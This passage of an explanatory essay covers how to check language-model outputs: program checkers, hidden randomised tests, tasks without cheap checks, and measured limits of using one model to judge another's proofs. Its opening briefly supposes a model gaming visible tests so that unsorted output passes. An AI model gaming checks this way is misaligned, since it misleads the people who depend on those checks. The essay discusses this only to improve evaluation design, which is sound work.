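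Blum's definition covers this problem by requiring a checker to work even against a program written by someone who has read the checker's code. Visible tests with fixed answers can't meet that standard. Testers can come closer by keeping the tests where the model can't read or edit them, choosing inputs at random after the model has finished, and using a general check instead of stored answers where one exists. For example, it would be hard for a model to write a routine that passes the two-part sorting check on random lists without sorting them.

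### Tasks without a cheap check

Much of what people want from language models has no such check. Suppose a woman asks whether to accept a job in another city. Sensible people might disagree about the answer, and even years later she won't know how the other choice would have turned out. A program could check parts of the advice, such as the salary after tax, but not the recommendation.

The right answer to a forecast is known only after the event, too late to help the person who has to act on it. Even then, if a model gave a 70 percent chance of rain, neither rain nor a dry day proves it wrong. A user can test whether rain follows about 70 percent of the time over several hundred such forecasts. From this she can learn how good the model is on average, but not whether to trust tomorrow's forecast.

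Long tasks with real-world effects add another difficulty. Suppose an agent moves a company's customer records to a new system. A program can count the records and compare them with the originals, but it is much harder to confirm that the agent did nothing else, such as sending customers a mistaken notice. By the time anyone checks, the notice may have gone out. Blum's checkers also rely on running a program again on other inputs. A company can rehearse the move on a copy of its system, but it can't unsend an email to see what would have happened without it.

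### Another model as judge

When no quick check exists, developers often have a second model judge the answer. This is easiest to evaluate in mathematics, where experts can grade the same work. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) had six models judge proofs of competition problems, written in ordinary language and already graded by human experts. They measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of correct proofs a judge accepts and the share of flawed proofs it rejects. Scores ranged from 76.6 percent for a small open model to 87.7 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Newer models may well do better.

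When judges accepted flawed proofs, they typically either repeated the faulty reasoning and approved it, or filled a gap with their own argument and gave the proof credit for it. The wording of the instructions also made a large difference. Telling judges to grade strictly, step by step, led them to reject many correct proofs and lowered one leading model's accuracy by 27.3 percentage points.

Naik and colleagues improved the smaller models by running each one 12 times with eight different sets of instructions and accepting a proof only if at least eight of the 12 verdicts were favourable. On one set of problems, this raised a small model's accuracy from 75.5 to 85.2 percent. Unlike repeating Freivalds's test with fresh coin tosses, rerunning a judge can't reduce the error indefinitely, because the proof itself often causes the mistake. A judge that misses a subtle gap once is likely to miss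 it again.

A judge's approval is also less reliable when the model being judged is often wrong. Suppose a judge accepts 90 percent of correct proofs and 10 percent of flawed ones. If 800 of 1,000 proofs are correct, the judge accepts 720 correct proofs and 20 flawed ones, so fewer than 3 percent of the accepted proofs are wrong. If the problems are harder and only 10 of the 1,000 proofs are correct, the judge accepts 9 correct proofs and 99 flawed ones, so 92 percent of the accepted proofs are wrong. The judge's approval is therefore least reliable on hard problems, where people most need help. Lean's kernel doesn't have this weakness, because it rejects flawed proofs however many of them a model produces.

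Advice and other open-ended tasks are harder still, because nobody can measure the judge's error rate without a collection of answers that experts agree on. The judge and the model it is judging may also make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's separately written programs did, especially if both models learned from similar text. A judge's approval can still help sort many answers or decide which ones a person should read first. But the judge's error rate on mathematical proofs doesn't carry over to career advice, and agreement between two models is weak evidence that the woman should take the job.
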